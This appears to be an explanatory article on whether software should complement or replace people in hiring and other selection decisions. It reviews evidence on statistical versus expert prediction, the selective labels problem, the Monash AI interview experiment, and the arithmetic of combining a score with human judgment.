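# Should AI complement or replace human judgment in selection decisions?

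## What does it mean for AI to complement or replace human judgment?

A selection decision is a choice of some candidates from a pool before anyone can know how they will perform. Employers choose among job applicants, research funders among proposals, and investors among young companies. People used to do this by reading files and talking to candidates, sometimes with the help of a test score. Software now does part of the work. It complements human judgment when it helps a person make the choice, and replaces human judgment when its output determines the choice. Many arrangements fall between the two, and the same arrangement can complement judgment for one applicant and replace it for another.

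### From application to decision

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), an interview study of 22 US recruiters, divides recruiting into five stages. A manager designs the job by setting its duties and required qualifications. Recruiters then find candidates by advertising or approaching people directly. They screen applications against the requirements and interview the applicants who pass. Finally, a hiring manager makes an offer. Selection for grants and investments follows roughly the same stages under other names.

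Most candidates are eliminated early, at the screening stage. The Irish Times (November 2026), in *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage*, reports that 5% of applications lead to an interview and that AI filters reject the vast majority. Much of the appeal of AI screening comes from the volume of applications. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022.

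A selector can make two errors: reject a good candidate or accept a poor one. Which candidates count as good depends on the *criterion*, the researchers' term for the later outcome that the selector wants to predict. For a sales job, it might be revenue in the first year. Selectors often use whatever outcome they can record. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) built screening models for a large US firm and trained them to predict whether an applicant, if interviewed, would receive and accept an offer. They had job ratings for only a small subset of the people hired. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports that Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, does not know whether employers hire the candidates its recruiters contact, so it trained its recommendation software on whether those candidates answered favourably. A model that predicts replies very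 well can still predict job performance poorly.

*Validity* is the correlation between a judgment made at selection and the criterion. When the criterion is sales, an interviewer's ratings have high validity if the applicants rated highest go on to sell the most, and zero validity if ratings and sales are unrelated.

### One screen, seen from two sides

Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten jobs, 100 of them would do the work well, and a screen selects 200 applicants for interviews. The hypothetical figures below describe a fairly useful screen.

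| | Good | Not good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Rejected | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The screen raised the share of good applicants in the employer's pool from one in ten to three in ten, leaving 60 good people for ten jobs. Its validity, the correlation between passing the screen and being good, is 0.33. A random draw of 200 would pass 20 good applicants and have a validity of zero. Even a faultless screen would reach only 0.67, because it would have to fill 100 of its 200 places with people who are not good. The employer has reason to be pleased on any of these measures.

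The same screen has a 40% chance of rejecting a good applicant. Those 40 applicants receive the same message as the 760 and have no way to find out that the screen was wrong.

The employer does not find out about the 40 either, because they go and work somewhere else. It does meet the 140 poor candidates, who take up time at interview, and if it hires one by mistake it finds out within months. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this gap in the evidence its name, the *selective labels* problem. It uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge lets the defendant go. Similarly, an employer sees job performance only for the people it hired. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) uses loans to explain who bears the cost of each error. The lender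 bears the cost when a borrower defaults, an error it can observe. If it refuses someone who would have repaid, it cannot observe the error, and the cost falls mainly on the applicant.

The gap also makes it hard to know whether software would do better than the people it might replace. Suppose a recruiter ran the screen above, and the employer is considering software that would also pass 200 applicants. The two agree on 150 applicants, of whom 50 prove good. The recruiter's other 50 picks include 10 good ones, for a total of 60. The software's other 50 picks are people the recruiter turned away, so nobody has outcomes for them. The software's total could therefore be anywhere from 50 to 100, and it beats the recruiter only if more than 10 of those 50 are good. In general, according to D'Amour, the uncertainty in such a comparison grows in proportion to the share of candidates whom people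 rejected and the software would have accepted.

Training suffers as well. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model fitted to observed outcomes estimates how likely success is for an applicant whom a recruiter has already thought promising. Its users mistake this for the estimate they want, which is how likely any applicant is to succeed.

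An employer can find out whether the applicants it rejected were good only by giving some of them a chance. If it interviewed 50 of the 800 at random, it would expect to find two or three good ones, so it would learn little for the effort. Li and colleagues built one of their models to do something similar more efficiently. Among applicants with equal predicted prospects, the model favours those whose predictions are least certain, and it is then updated with their outcomes.

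### What the software is allowed to do

Software can enter this process with very different amounts of authority. The table runs from least to most.

| Role | What the software does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Transcribes and summarises an interview | Judges the candidate, from material the software has prepared |
| Score beside the file | Shows "82% match" next to a CV | Reads the CV and decides how much weight the score deserves |
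| Second reader | Gives its own verdict on the same file | Gives a separate verdict and settles disagreements |
| Ranking | Puts 1,000 applicants in order | Chooses how far down the list to read |
| Rejecting, subject to check | Moves 800 applicants to a reject pile | May take some of them out again |
| Deciding alone | Sends the rejections and invitations | Sets the cut-off, and perhaps looks at the totals |

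AI can have more influence in the lower roles than it seems to. The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed mostly described AI as a help with minor tasks, but they also used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and to summarise the answers. A hiring manager who reads only the summary judges the answers by what the software included.

One product can also belong in several rows, depending on how a client uses it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that scored applicants on how they played a set of online games. Pymetrics gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and marked anyone below 0.5 "do not recommend". Some clients saw finer grades, such as five tiers, which a recruiter could treat as a score to weigh alongside the applicant's file. But positions drew 2,404 applications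 on average, too many for staff to read, so Bommasani and colleagues count "do not recommend" as a rejection. Pymetrics gave that mark to 41.8% of applications.

Employers and regulators often describe an acceptable arrangement as one with a *human in the loop*. Kaya and Bogers take their definitions from Methnani and colleagues' *Let Me Take Over*. A person in the loop takes part in every decision the system makes. A person *on the loop* watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong. When people are *out of the loop*, the system runs without them. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* uses a looser definition of "in the loop" for recruitment software, requiring only that a person be able to intervene in every decision. A recruiter who could open any of 800 rejected files but opens none is in the loop under the looser definition and at best on the loop under the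 stricter one.

The stricter sense, in which a person reviews or makes each decision the software contributes to, is more useful. Even in that sense, the phrase covers the first three rows of the table, and the fifth if someone checks every rejection. Ranking is harder to classify, because if a recruiter reads the top 100 files out of 1,000, a person has decided about only those 100 applicants. Similarly, people at pymetrics' clients chose among the recommended applicants and typically rejected the others unread. So an employer can truthfully say that a person makes every hiring decision even when software alone makes most of the rejections. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* also equates more human control with less risk. That may be true of some risks, but more human control does not necessarily improve accuracy, since a person who overrules a good score adds errors of their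 own.

### Words for what people do with a recommendation

An *override* is a human decision that goes against the software's recommendation, as when a recruiter interviews someone marked "do not recommend". Overrides happen where the number of applicants is manageable. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier work in which applicants from the bottom half of a ranking reached the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

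*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues about advancing the 15% of applicants approved by an AI agent to interview "almost blindly", while still feeling in control because the responsibility remained with the recruiter. The opposite, *algorithm aversion*, is the tendency to reject an automated recommendation even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. For example, a manager might see the software misjudge one engineer and ignore its scores from then on, even though they have predicted better than the manager's own ratings. Neither term fits every case of agreement or disagreement, since it is sensible to follow a good score or ignore a bad one.

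Two more terms describe results. *Augmentation* means that people working with AI do better than people alone, and *synergy* means that they do better than either people or AI alone. Suppose recruiters working alone pass 60 of the 100 good applicants, and software working alone passes 70. If recruiters using the software pass 65, there is augmentation but not synergy, because the software alone would have passed five more good applicants. If they pass 75, there is synergy. A vendor can truthfully advertise the first result as an improvement, so a comparison with the software alone is worth requesting.

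### How widely employers use it

Estimates of employers' AI use for 2026 differ widely, mainly because the surveys measure different things. For *The State of AI in HR 2026*, SHRM surveyed more than 1,700 human resources (HR) staff from its research panel in December 2025. Of these, 39% said their organisation used AI somewhere in HR, and 27% said it used AI for recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Bommasani and colleagues cite a figure of over 90% for US employers that use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. That figure probably includes a lot of simple filtering that SHRM's respondents would not have called AI.

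How much authority employers give the software is harder to establish. A 2026 survey by the résumé company Resume Genius, summarised in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, found that 6% of hiring managers let AI advance or reject candidates with limited human review. *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026), from another résumé company, MyPerfectResume, reports on 1,000 US HR employees. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65% of them said AI rejects applicants before a person reviews them. The wording may explain some of the gap. For example, a filter that discards everyone without a nursing licence rejects people automatically, but it applies a rule that a person wrote. Resume Genius counted such rules separately, at 19%. Both companies sell help with getting past these filters, so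 neither figure should carry much weight.

### Three positions

Some researchers would replace people wherever a score is more accurate. They can cite a line of studies, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, in which statistical models predicted outcomes better than experts did. Li and colleagues estimate, after correcting for the missing outcomes, that the firm would hire 27% to 32% of the applicants their models picked for interview, compared with 10% of those its recruiters picked. If the score is better, every override is more likely to do harm than good, and the 40 wrongly rejected applicants are no better off if a person made the mistake. However, the score may be more accurate at predicting the wrong criterion, and selective labels leave room for doubt about how accurate it is.

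Many practitioners want people to make the decisions and AI to inform them. In written answers, SHRM's respondents insisted that AI should support human judgment, not replace it. A recruiter may know things that no file contains, such as why the last two people left the team, and an applicant can ask a recruiter for reasons. The case for this arrangement depends on the person actually making the decision. Recruiters in Surati and colleagues' study believed they were doing so, but some forwarded the software's choices without looking at them.

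A third proposal is to give software and people different parts of the task, with neither checking the other's work. Software might ask every applicant the same questions and record the answers, which recruiters might then judge. Each does the part it does best, and nobody has to decide when to overrule a score. Whether the software replaces human judgment depends largely on which parts it is given. If it rejects 800 people, it has replaced human judgment entirely for those 800, even though the process as a whole is shared.

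The disagreement is partly about whether people who use a score make more accurate decisions than the score alone. If they regularly did, there would be little case for removing them on grounds of accuracy. Their defenders would need another reason to keep them if they regularly did worse. One possible reason is that an applicant may be owed a decision by a person even if it is less accurate, which is a moral claim that evidence about validity can't settle.

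## Does a score pick better than a person?

How much a person can add to a score depends partly on how well each does alone. Researchers have compared the two for almost a century, mostly with formulas simple enough to work out on paper. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole from Illinois prisons. For each person, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and number of earlier offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. According to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), the psychiatrists did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided.

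When Paul Meehl reviewed the evidence in a 1954 book, there were about 20 such comparisons. By Grove and Meehl's account, the statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every one.

### Combining facts by rule or by judgment

These studies give a person and a formula facts about the same cases and test which combines them into the better prediction. They do not test whether people notice useful things. The person often has more information than the formula. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted new students' college grades from an aptitude score, the school record, several other tests, an eight-page form and an interview. A formula that used only the aptitude score and the school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

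Grove and Meehl later reviewed 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula clearly won in 64 and the experts in 8, and the other 64 were close to ties. A clear win meant a gap of roughly 60% correct against 50%. The eight studies where experts won had nothing obvious in common, and experience made little difference to how well the experts did. The full report of that analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the formula's average advantage at about 10%. Grove and Meehl would award the ties to the formula because it usually costs less.

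The best summary for hiring and admissions is *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013). They pooled 25 samples in which experts and a formula predicted the same outcome, and looked for comparisons where the experts had all the information the formula had. The table gives the average validities. The strict estimate allows for the fact that weights that fit one group of employees well usually fit the next group less well.

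| Outcome | Formula | Formula, strict estimate | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The gap for job performance is large. If an employer hires the top tenth of applicants using a method with a validity of 0.44, its hires will perform, on average, 0.77 standard deviations better than the typical applicant, compared with 0.49 for a validity of 0.28. The gap for advancement disappears under the strict estimate, and the training figures come from only 188 people.

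A formula can predict better than people even when its weights are not carefully chosen. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, by the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), describes a study in which 80 graduate students in Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures. On average, their predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. A formula with weights estimated from the data reached 0.57 on new cases, and one that weighted the ten measures equally reached 0.60. When Dawes and a colleague drew the weights at random, fixing only whether each measure should count for or against a student, the formulas averaged 0.51.

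Random weights work because totals built from the same measures resemble one another. If two measures are unrelated, a total that counts the first one double still correlates 0.80 with a total that counts the second one double. Most of the skill therefore lies in choosing the measures and knowing whether a higher value on each predicts a better or worse outcome, and people are good at that. Dawes cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, in which expert doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. The ratings were unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the doctors' recorded features did predict survival.

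### Why people lose information that a rule keeps

A formula applies the same weights to every applicant. A recruiter may count experience heavily for one applicant and manner at interview for the next, or mark more generously after lunch. Kuncel and colleagues use a framework called the *lens model* to work out what such variation costs. A researcher first finds the weights that best reproduce a judge's ratings, which describe the judge's usual policy. The judge's validity, *r*, then splits into parts:

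*r* = *E* × *G* × *S* + *C* × √(1 − *E*²) × √(1 − *S*²)

Here *E* is the validity of the best formula, *G* is the correlation between that formula's predictions and those of the judge's usual policy, and *S* is how closely the judge follows that policy. *C* stands for insight, and is positive if the judge's departures from the policy tend to be right about things the formula misses.

A hypothetical judge with an *E* of 0.44, a *G* of 0.9 and an *S* of 0.7 would have a validity of 0.28 without insight (*C* = 0), which happens to equal the experts' average for job performance. A formula that applied the judge's usual weights consistently would reach 0.40. To match the best formula's 0.44, the judge would need a *C* of about 0.25. According to research that Kuncel and colleagues cite, *C* is typically zero or very small.

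The same arithmetic explains an odd result in Dawes's review. In the Illinois study, a formula fitted to a student's own predictions beat that student in all 80 cases. The average validity was 0.33 for the students and 0.50 for the formulas. The students knew roughly what mattered but applied it inconsistently. Some of their departures from the formula may have been insightful, but there were too few good ones to offset the rest.

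### The Monash experiment

Most of these studies are decades old, and their formulas combined numbers that people had already recorded. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial tool that scores what applicants say in an interview. From April 2024, the researchers advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators across the United States on behalf of an organisation that was hiring, and received 3,296 applications.

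The experiment assigned applicants at random. A control group of 667 only had to confirm that they were still interested, and 94 were invited to a live Zoom interview. The other 2,535 were invited to a recorded interview, in which the applicant answers five set questions on audio or video with no interviewer present. In the control group 85% continued, compared with 68% of those invited to a live interview and 40% of those invited to a recorded one. Telling applicants that AI would assess the recording made no significant difference.

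The recorded interview put off strong applicants too. Among applicants whose CVs scored in the top tenth, 92% of the control group continued, compared with 44% of the recorded group. An employer could therefore score applicants more accurately but lose many of the strongest ones. Women's completion rate for the recorded interview was also five percentage points lower than men's.

In the main comparison, the software and four professional recruiters scored 1,019 completed interviews from 0 to 5 on qualities such as communication and adaptability. The software used only the transcripts. Its maker had trained it on more than 125,000 earlier interviews, each rated by two or three experts, so it resembles Dawes's formulas fitted to judges' ratings. It uses an older, smaller kind of language model than today's chatbots do. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings and used the same scoring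 guide. They did not know that software was scoring the same people or that they were in an experiment. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.43.

About a year later, Avery and colleagues found LinkedIn profiles for roughly 80% of the applicants. The validities below are calculated from the shares of variance they report.

| Outcome a year later | AI score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 0.14 | 0.08 |
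| In work, having been unemployed | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Senior job title | 0.12 | −0.03 |

The software predicted all three outcomes better than the recruiters did, but neither predicted them well. About 44% of the applicants had a new job or role. The chance was about 51% for someone one standard deviation above average on the AI score, and 48% for someone equally far above average on the recruiters' score. A separate tool that only compared CVs with the job description predicted this outcome at least as well as the recruiters, who had heard the applicants speak.

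The size of the gap is also somewhat uncertain. Avery and colleagues registered the two employment outcomes in advance. If the software and the recruiters were equally good, a gap as large as the one they found with both scores in the same model would arise by chance 5% to 10% of the time on each of those outcomes. The gap in seniority is much less likely to be chance, but they added that outcome later. It uses each person's most recent job title, and for anyone who had not changed jobs, that was the title they already held when they applied.

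#### Men, women and minorities

The software scored women 0.19 standard deviations higher than the recruiters did, and under-represented minorities 0.21 higher. Nearly all of the minority applicants were Black or Hispanic. Men made up 59% of the interviewees, 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the software's top quarter. Minority applicants made up 32% of the interviewees, 30% of the recruiters' top quarter and 37% of the software's top quarter.

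The software may have been correcting human prejudice, but the recruiters' shortlist was closer to the make-up of the pool. A US rule of thumb flags a selection process when one group's selection rate falls below four-fifths of the highest group's. On these figures, men reached the software's top quarter at about 65% of the rate for women, which the rule would flag. Women reached the recruiters' top quarter at about 84% of the rate for men, just above the threshold. Avery and colleagues found that each score predicted outcomes about equally well for men and women and for minority and other applicants. That doesn't show whether men and women with the same score went on to do equally well, which we would need to know to judge which shortlist was fairer.

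#### What went wrong in the recruiters' scores

Each recruiter scored about 250 interviews in random order over 15 days, so applicant quality should not have varied with the time of day. But scores were lowest in the late morning and rose towards the evening. Scores given late in the day were also worse at predicting new jobs.

The recruiters seem to have made up their minds early in each interview. Their score for the first answer correlated above 0.80 with their score for every later one, whereas the software's scores for different answers correlated at about 0.5. The recruiters' later scores also added almost nothing to the prediction, while the software's later scores improved it. If the recruiters had judged each answer afresh, their later scores should have improved the prediction too, even if applicants who gave a good first answer tended to be good applicants.

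The recruiters also gave many people similar marks. Nearly half the marks fell between 3 and 4, and so many people tied that the recruiters' top 10% and top 25% were the same list. The recruiters who used more of the scale tended to predict better, but four recruiters are too few to establish that.

Inconsistency between recruiters explains only part of the gap. All four recruiters scored the same sample of 100 applicants, and their scores correlated at 0.66. At that level of agreement, averaging the scores of any number of similar recruiters would raise their validity for new jobs from 0.08 to about 0.10 at most, still below the software's 0.14. If the gap is real, the recruiters also shared some mistaken ideas about what a good answer sounds like, or the recordings distracted them with details missing from the transcripts.

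### Accurate about what?

The Monash experiment avoids the selective labels problem because a LinkedIn profile shows a new job whoever the employer is, so a low score did not prevent an applicant's outcome from being recorded. But few employers would choose its criterion, which was finding a job within a year. A new job shows that some other employer wanted the applicant, but it is little evidence of how well the applicant then worked. Someone who stayed in a good job counts as a failure. The result may also be partly circular, because more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same interview platform. If some of these applicants found work by passing the same software elsewhere, its scores helped to bring about the outcome they predicted.

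The older studies have the opposite weakness. Grades and supervisors' ratings are closer to what a university or an employer wants, but they exist only for people who were admitted or hired. This can bias the comparison as well as make it less precise. Suppose a recruiter and a formula are equally good, each with a validity of 0.40 among all applicants, and their scores correlate at 0.50. The recruiter alone chooses the top fifth. Everyone hired has a high rating from the recruiter, so those ratings vary too little to predict much. If scores are normally distributed, the recruiter's validity among the people hired falls to 0.20, while the formula's falls only to 0.29. A researcher using the company's records would wrongly conclude that the formula was better.

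Kuncel and colleagues could not correct for this and expected that a correction would widen the formula's lead. That is right if selection narrowed the range of both sets of scores equally, but not if the experts in the study had also chosen the people. One of Dawes's best-known examples has this flaw, because the University of Oregon admissions committee had admitted all the students in it. The committee's ratings predicted how professors later rated those students with a validity of 0.19, compared with 0.48 for an equally weighted formula. The committee's figure is based on only 23 of the students.

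The distortion cannot explain every result in the literature. The Illinois students were predicting the grades of people someone else had admitted, and they still did worse than the formula, 0.33 to 0.60. The recruiters in the Monash experiment had not chosen the applicants either. The case for formulas is strongest in studies like these, where the judges had no say in whose outcomes were observed.

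Critics have long complained that the outcomes in this research are short-term and shallow. Dawes agreed, because a study of students' eventual careers would take at least 20 years. But Dawes saw no reason why people who predict next year's grades less accurately than a formula would be better than it at predicting more distant outcomes. Dawes also noted that critics had not produced a counterexample in 25 years. This is a good answer to the claim that experts are better at predicting long-term outcomes, but it does not help an employer whose formula predicts ratings from supervisors who favour people who are pleasant to manage.

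Some recent work on chatbots doesn't measure outcomes. In *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, Abril, Rangel and Zanoni (2025) gave 277 recruiters in Ecuador ten vacancies, each with two candidates who had similar qualifications but differed in gender, migrant status or sexual orientation. They gave the same choices to copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The recruiters agreed with the model's typical choice only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Without outcomes, we can't tell whether the recruiters or the model chose better, and the candidates were so similar that there may have been no better choice.

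### Learning about people nobody interviewed

A model trained on a company's past decisions repeats their patterns, even where the company had little evidence. Suppose a firm has interviewed 400 graduates of one university and hired 60, or 15%. It has interviewed ten graduates of another college and hired one, or 10%. A model that ranks applicants by their predicted chance of being hired will favour the university's graduates every time. The firm then interviews nobody else from the college, so it gets no new evidence to correct the 10% estimate, even if the true figure is 25%.

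In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li and colleagues address this by giving a bonus to candidates whose prospects are uncertain. A simple version adds the standard error, a measure of how far off an estimate is likely to be. The university's 15% comes from 400 cases and has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, for a total of 16.8. The college's 10% comes from ten cases and has a standard error of 9.5 points, for a total of 19.5, so its graduates now get interviews. If the firm has hired only 10% of them after 100 interviews, the standard error falls to 3 points and the total to 13, and the model ranks the university's graduates higher again. If the figure is nearer 25%, the firm has found good people whom the first model would have kept rejecting.

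This means the firm interviews some people who look less promising on current evidence. A large employer that fills the same job hundreds of times can make up for that by choosing better later, but a firm that hires two people a year probably can't.

The bonus fills in missing outcomes, but it doesn't change which outcome the model predicts. Li and colleagues' models predicted hiring, so their advantage over the firm's recruiters was in finding people whom its interviewers and managers would choose. If those interviewers undervalue some kind of applicant, a model that explores will learn from their rejections to undervalue those applicants too.

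### Which jobs

The evidence with the most useful criterion, supervisors' ratings, comes from a fairly narrow set of jobs. The studies that Kuncel and colleagues pooled include managers, military recruiters and candidates for officer training, many of whom went through days of tests and exercises that gave the formula good data to combine. In those studies, "more accurate" means a closer match with the supervisors' ratings. In the Monash experiment, it means a slightly better forecast of who would find work after applying for one of three technology jobs, and in Li and colleagues' study, a better forecast of whom one large firm would hire.

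It is harder to build a formula for rare and complex jobs, since an organisation that appoints one research director a decade will never have enough cases to fit one. It can still write down the weights before it sees the candidates, and Dawes's results suggest that rough weights would be good enough. For such jobs, Kuncel and colleagues propose that experts make specific, checkable predictions about how each person will behave, so that evidence builds up even from a few appointments.

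## When does a second opinion improve a decision?

A person who predicts less accurately than a score can still improve a decision by adding information the score lacks. For example, a recruiter might have learned on the phone that an applicant is about to move abroad, which a score based only on CVs would miss. Whether combining the two predicts better than the score alone depends on how accurate each is, how much their information overlaps, and how much weight each gets.

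### The arithmetic of two opinions

Call the validities of the two opinions *r*₁ and *r*₂, and the correlation between them *r*₁₂. If an organisation gives each opinion the best possible weight, the combination has a validity of *R*, where

*R*² = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2·*r*₁·*r*₂·*r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

If it puts both opinions on the same scale and takes a simple average, the validity is

(*r*₁ + *r*₂) / √(2 + 2·*r*₁₂)

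The table applies both formulas to an AI with a validity of 0.50 and a person with a validity of 0.30.

| Correlation between the two opinions | Best weighting | Simple average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.583 | 0.566 |
| 0.3 | 0.524 | 0.496 |
| 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.447 |

When the two opinions correlate at 0.3, the best weighting counts the AI about 2.7 times as heavily as the person and raises validity from 0.50 with the AI alone to 0.52. A simple average does slightly worse than the AI alone. Even the best weighting brings only a modest gain. An employer using it to hire the top tenth of applicants would get people 0.92 standard deviations better than the typical applicant, compared with 0.88 using the AI alone, and would have to pay someone to assess every applicant.

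If the person's opinions correlate 0.6 with the AI's, the person adds nothing, whatever the weights. The AI's validity is 0.50, so the person would reach a validity of 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30 just by resembling the AI, and the person's validity is no higher than that. A weaker opinion helps only if its validity (*r*₂) is larger than the stronger opinion's validity times the correlation between the two (*r*₁ × *r*₁₂). If it is smaller, the formula gives the weaker opinion a negative weight, so the employer would have to lower applicants' scores the more highly the recruiter rated them.

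This condition also explains why experts who read the same facts as a good formula seldom improve on it. In the lens model, a judge without insight has a validity of *E* × *G* × *S*, and the judge's ratings correlate with the formula's predictions at *G* × *S*. The judge's validity therefore equals *r*₁ × *r*₁₂, the point at which the ratings add nothing to the formula. Kuncel and colleagues found evidence that insight is usually close to zero, which suggests that many experts are near this point.

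In the Monash interview experiment, the software's score had a validity of 0.14 for predicting whether candidates found a new job. The best weighting of the recruiters' and software's scores would barely exceed that, and a simple average would have a validity of 0.13. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that adding the recruiters' scores would have meaningfully improved the predictions.

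Dawes found that equal weights do almost as well as carefully fitted ones. Here too, at a correlation of 0.3, the simple average is only about 5% less valid than the best weighting. But the second opinion adds only about 5% to validity, so a small error in the weights is enough to cancel that gain.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An organisation can use past cases to estimate how much weight to give a score and a recruiter's own judgment. A recruiter who sees the score before deciding has to weigh the two by feel, and may not realise that both are based on the same evidence.

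In a simple example, an applicant's exam result, work sample and reference are uncorrelated, and each has a validity of 0.30. A recruiter who sees only the exam result and the work sample, and weighs them equally, has a validity of 0.42. If the recruiter then adds a software score based only on the work sample, the work sample counts twice and the recruiter's validity falls to 0.40, even though the score is relevant and correct. If the score is instead based on the work sample and the reference, adding it raises the recruiter's validity to 0.49, although counting each fact once would give 0.52.

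Researchers call this mistake *correlation neglect*. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, built a mathematical model of it. In their model, the benefit of showing someone a recommendation is the value of the new information in it, minus the damage that person does by combining it badly. The result depends on the overlap, meaning the share of the AI's information that the person already has:

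- With little overlap, even people who double-count do better with the AI than without it.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people worse. A better one helps them, until it becomes so accurate that it does better alone.
- With a lot of overlap, a person with AI is never the best arrangement. The organisation should use people alone until the AI is good enough, and then the AI alone.

Amin and colleagues conclude that an AI that keeps improving will eventually do better alone, at any degree of overlap, if people get no better at using it. But an organisation could use it better by recording the two opinions separately and combining them with a formula. This would avoid the double-counting and keep whatever the person had to add.

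Radiologists seem to misjudge how much weight to give an AI's second opinion. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes an experiment that the economist Alex Moehring and collaborators ran with hundreds of professional radiologists. The AI alone did better than about three-quarters of them, yet radiologists who saw its predictions did no better on average than those who did not. They changed their assessments in response to the predictions, but gave them too little weight compared with their own judgment and did not account for how often they and the AI were looking at the same information. When the AI was uncertain, seeing its prediction made them perform worse.

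Moehring suggests that people may do better with a slightly weaker AI that draws on different information. The formulas agree: replacing the AI that has a validity of 0.50 and correlates 0.6 with the person's opinion with one that has a validity of 0.45 and no such correlation raises the validity of the best weighting from 0.50 to 0.54, and that of the simple average from 0.45 to 0.53. An employer whose recruiters read CVs might therefore gain more from software that marks a work sample than from better software for reading CVs.

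### Testing whether people know something the score leaves out

A person who is less accurate than a formula may still know something useful, so comparing their accuracy cannot settle whether the person has anything to add. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) propose a more direct test in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. They pair past cases that have the same inputs to the formula. For each pair, they toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two judgments, then count how many errors the expert would have made with those swaps. They repeat this a thousand times. If the expert used only the information in the formula's inputs, the swapped judgments would be about as accurate as the real ones. If the real judgments are more accurate than almost all the swapped versions, the expert was using other information.

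The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Hospitals use a score based on nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure, to judge which of these patients need to be admitted. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% turned out to need it, and 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting only patients who scored above 1 would have been the correct decision for 60%, but would have missed 2% of those who needed care, compared with the 1% the doctors missed. A cut-off of 7 would have been correct for 79%, but would have missed 27% of the patients who needed care.

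The doctors evidently knew something that the score left out, perhaps whether a patient was taking blood thinners. The test compared 1,000 pairs of patients, and the two patients in each pair were identical on all nine facts. In 42 pairs, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed care and sent home the one who did not. They had done the reverse in only two pairs. In the rest, both patients got the same decision or had the same outcome. A hospital that looked only at the earlier figures might miss this and take the decision away from the doctors.

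The study could overstate how good the doctors' judgment was, because needing urgent treatment in hospital counted as a bad outcome and only admitted patients could receive it. But specialists, not the emergency doctors, usually decided on the treatment, and a wrongly discharged patient who came back within 30 days also counted. With 42 pairs against two, this bias is unlikely to explain the whole result.

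The test can show that an expert has useful knowledge, but not how much it helps or how to use it. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) develop the idea into a method for combining judgments. They group cases that none of the available algorithms can distinguish, then check within each group whether the expert's opinion predicts the outcome. Suppose half the applicants in one such group do well. If 60% of those the recruiter likes do well, compared with 40% of the others, the employer should raise its estimate by ten percentage points for applicants the recruiter likes and lower it by ten for the rest. If both figures are 50%, the employer should ignore the recruiter's opinion for that group.

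One study compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms at finding collapsed lungs in 500 X-rays. Overall, the radiologists and algorithms did about equally well. But all eight algorithms reported a collapse in the same 148 patients, nearly 30% of the sample, and some of those patients did not have one. Within this group, the radiologists correctly cleared 19% to 48% of the patients without a collapsed lung, but missed 7% to 27% of the real cases. By the study's measure, each radiologist did better on this group than every algorithm. However, the study used the majority opinion of five other radiologists as the correct answer, so any habit that radiologists share would have counted as accuracy.

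Another example is closer to selection. People looked at photographs of teams that had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed which teams had succeeded. An algorithm that used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the best group of people. Among teams that the algorithm rated alike, people's guesses still predicted success. But the guesses added information only because the algorithm worked from a list of features. Current models can process the photograph itself and might detect whatever the people noticed, so an organisation would need to test again whether people's guesses add information whenever it changes its software.

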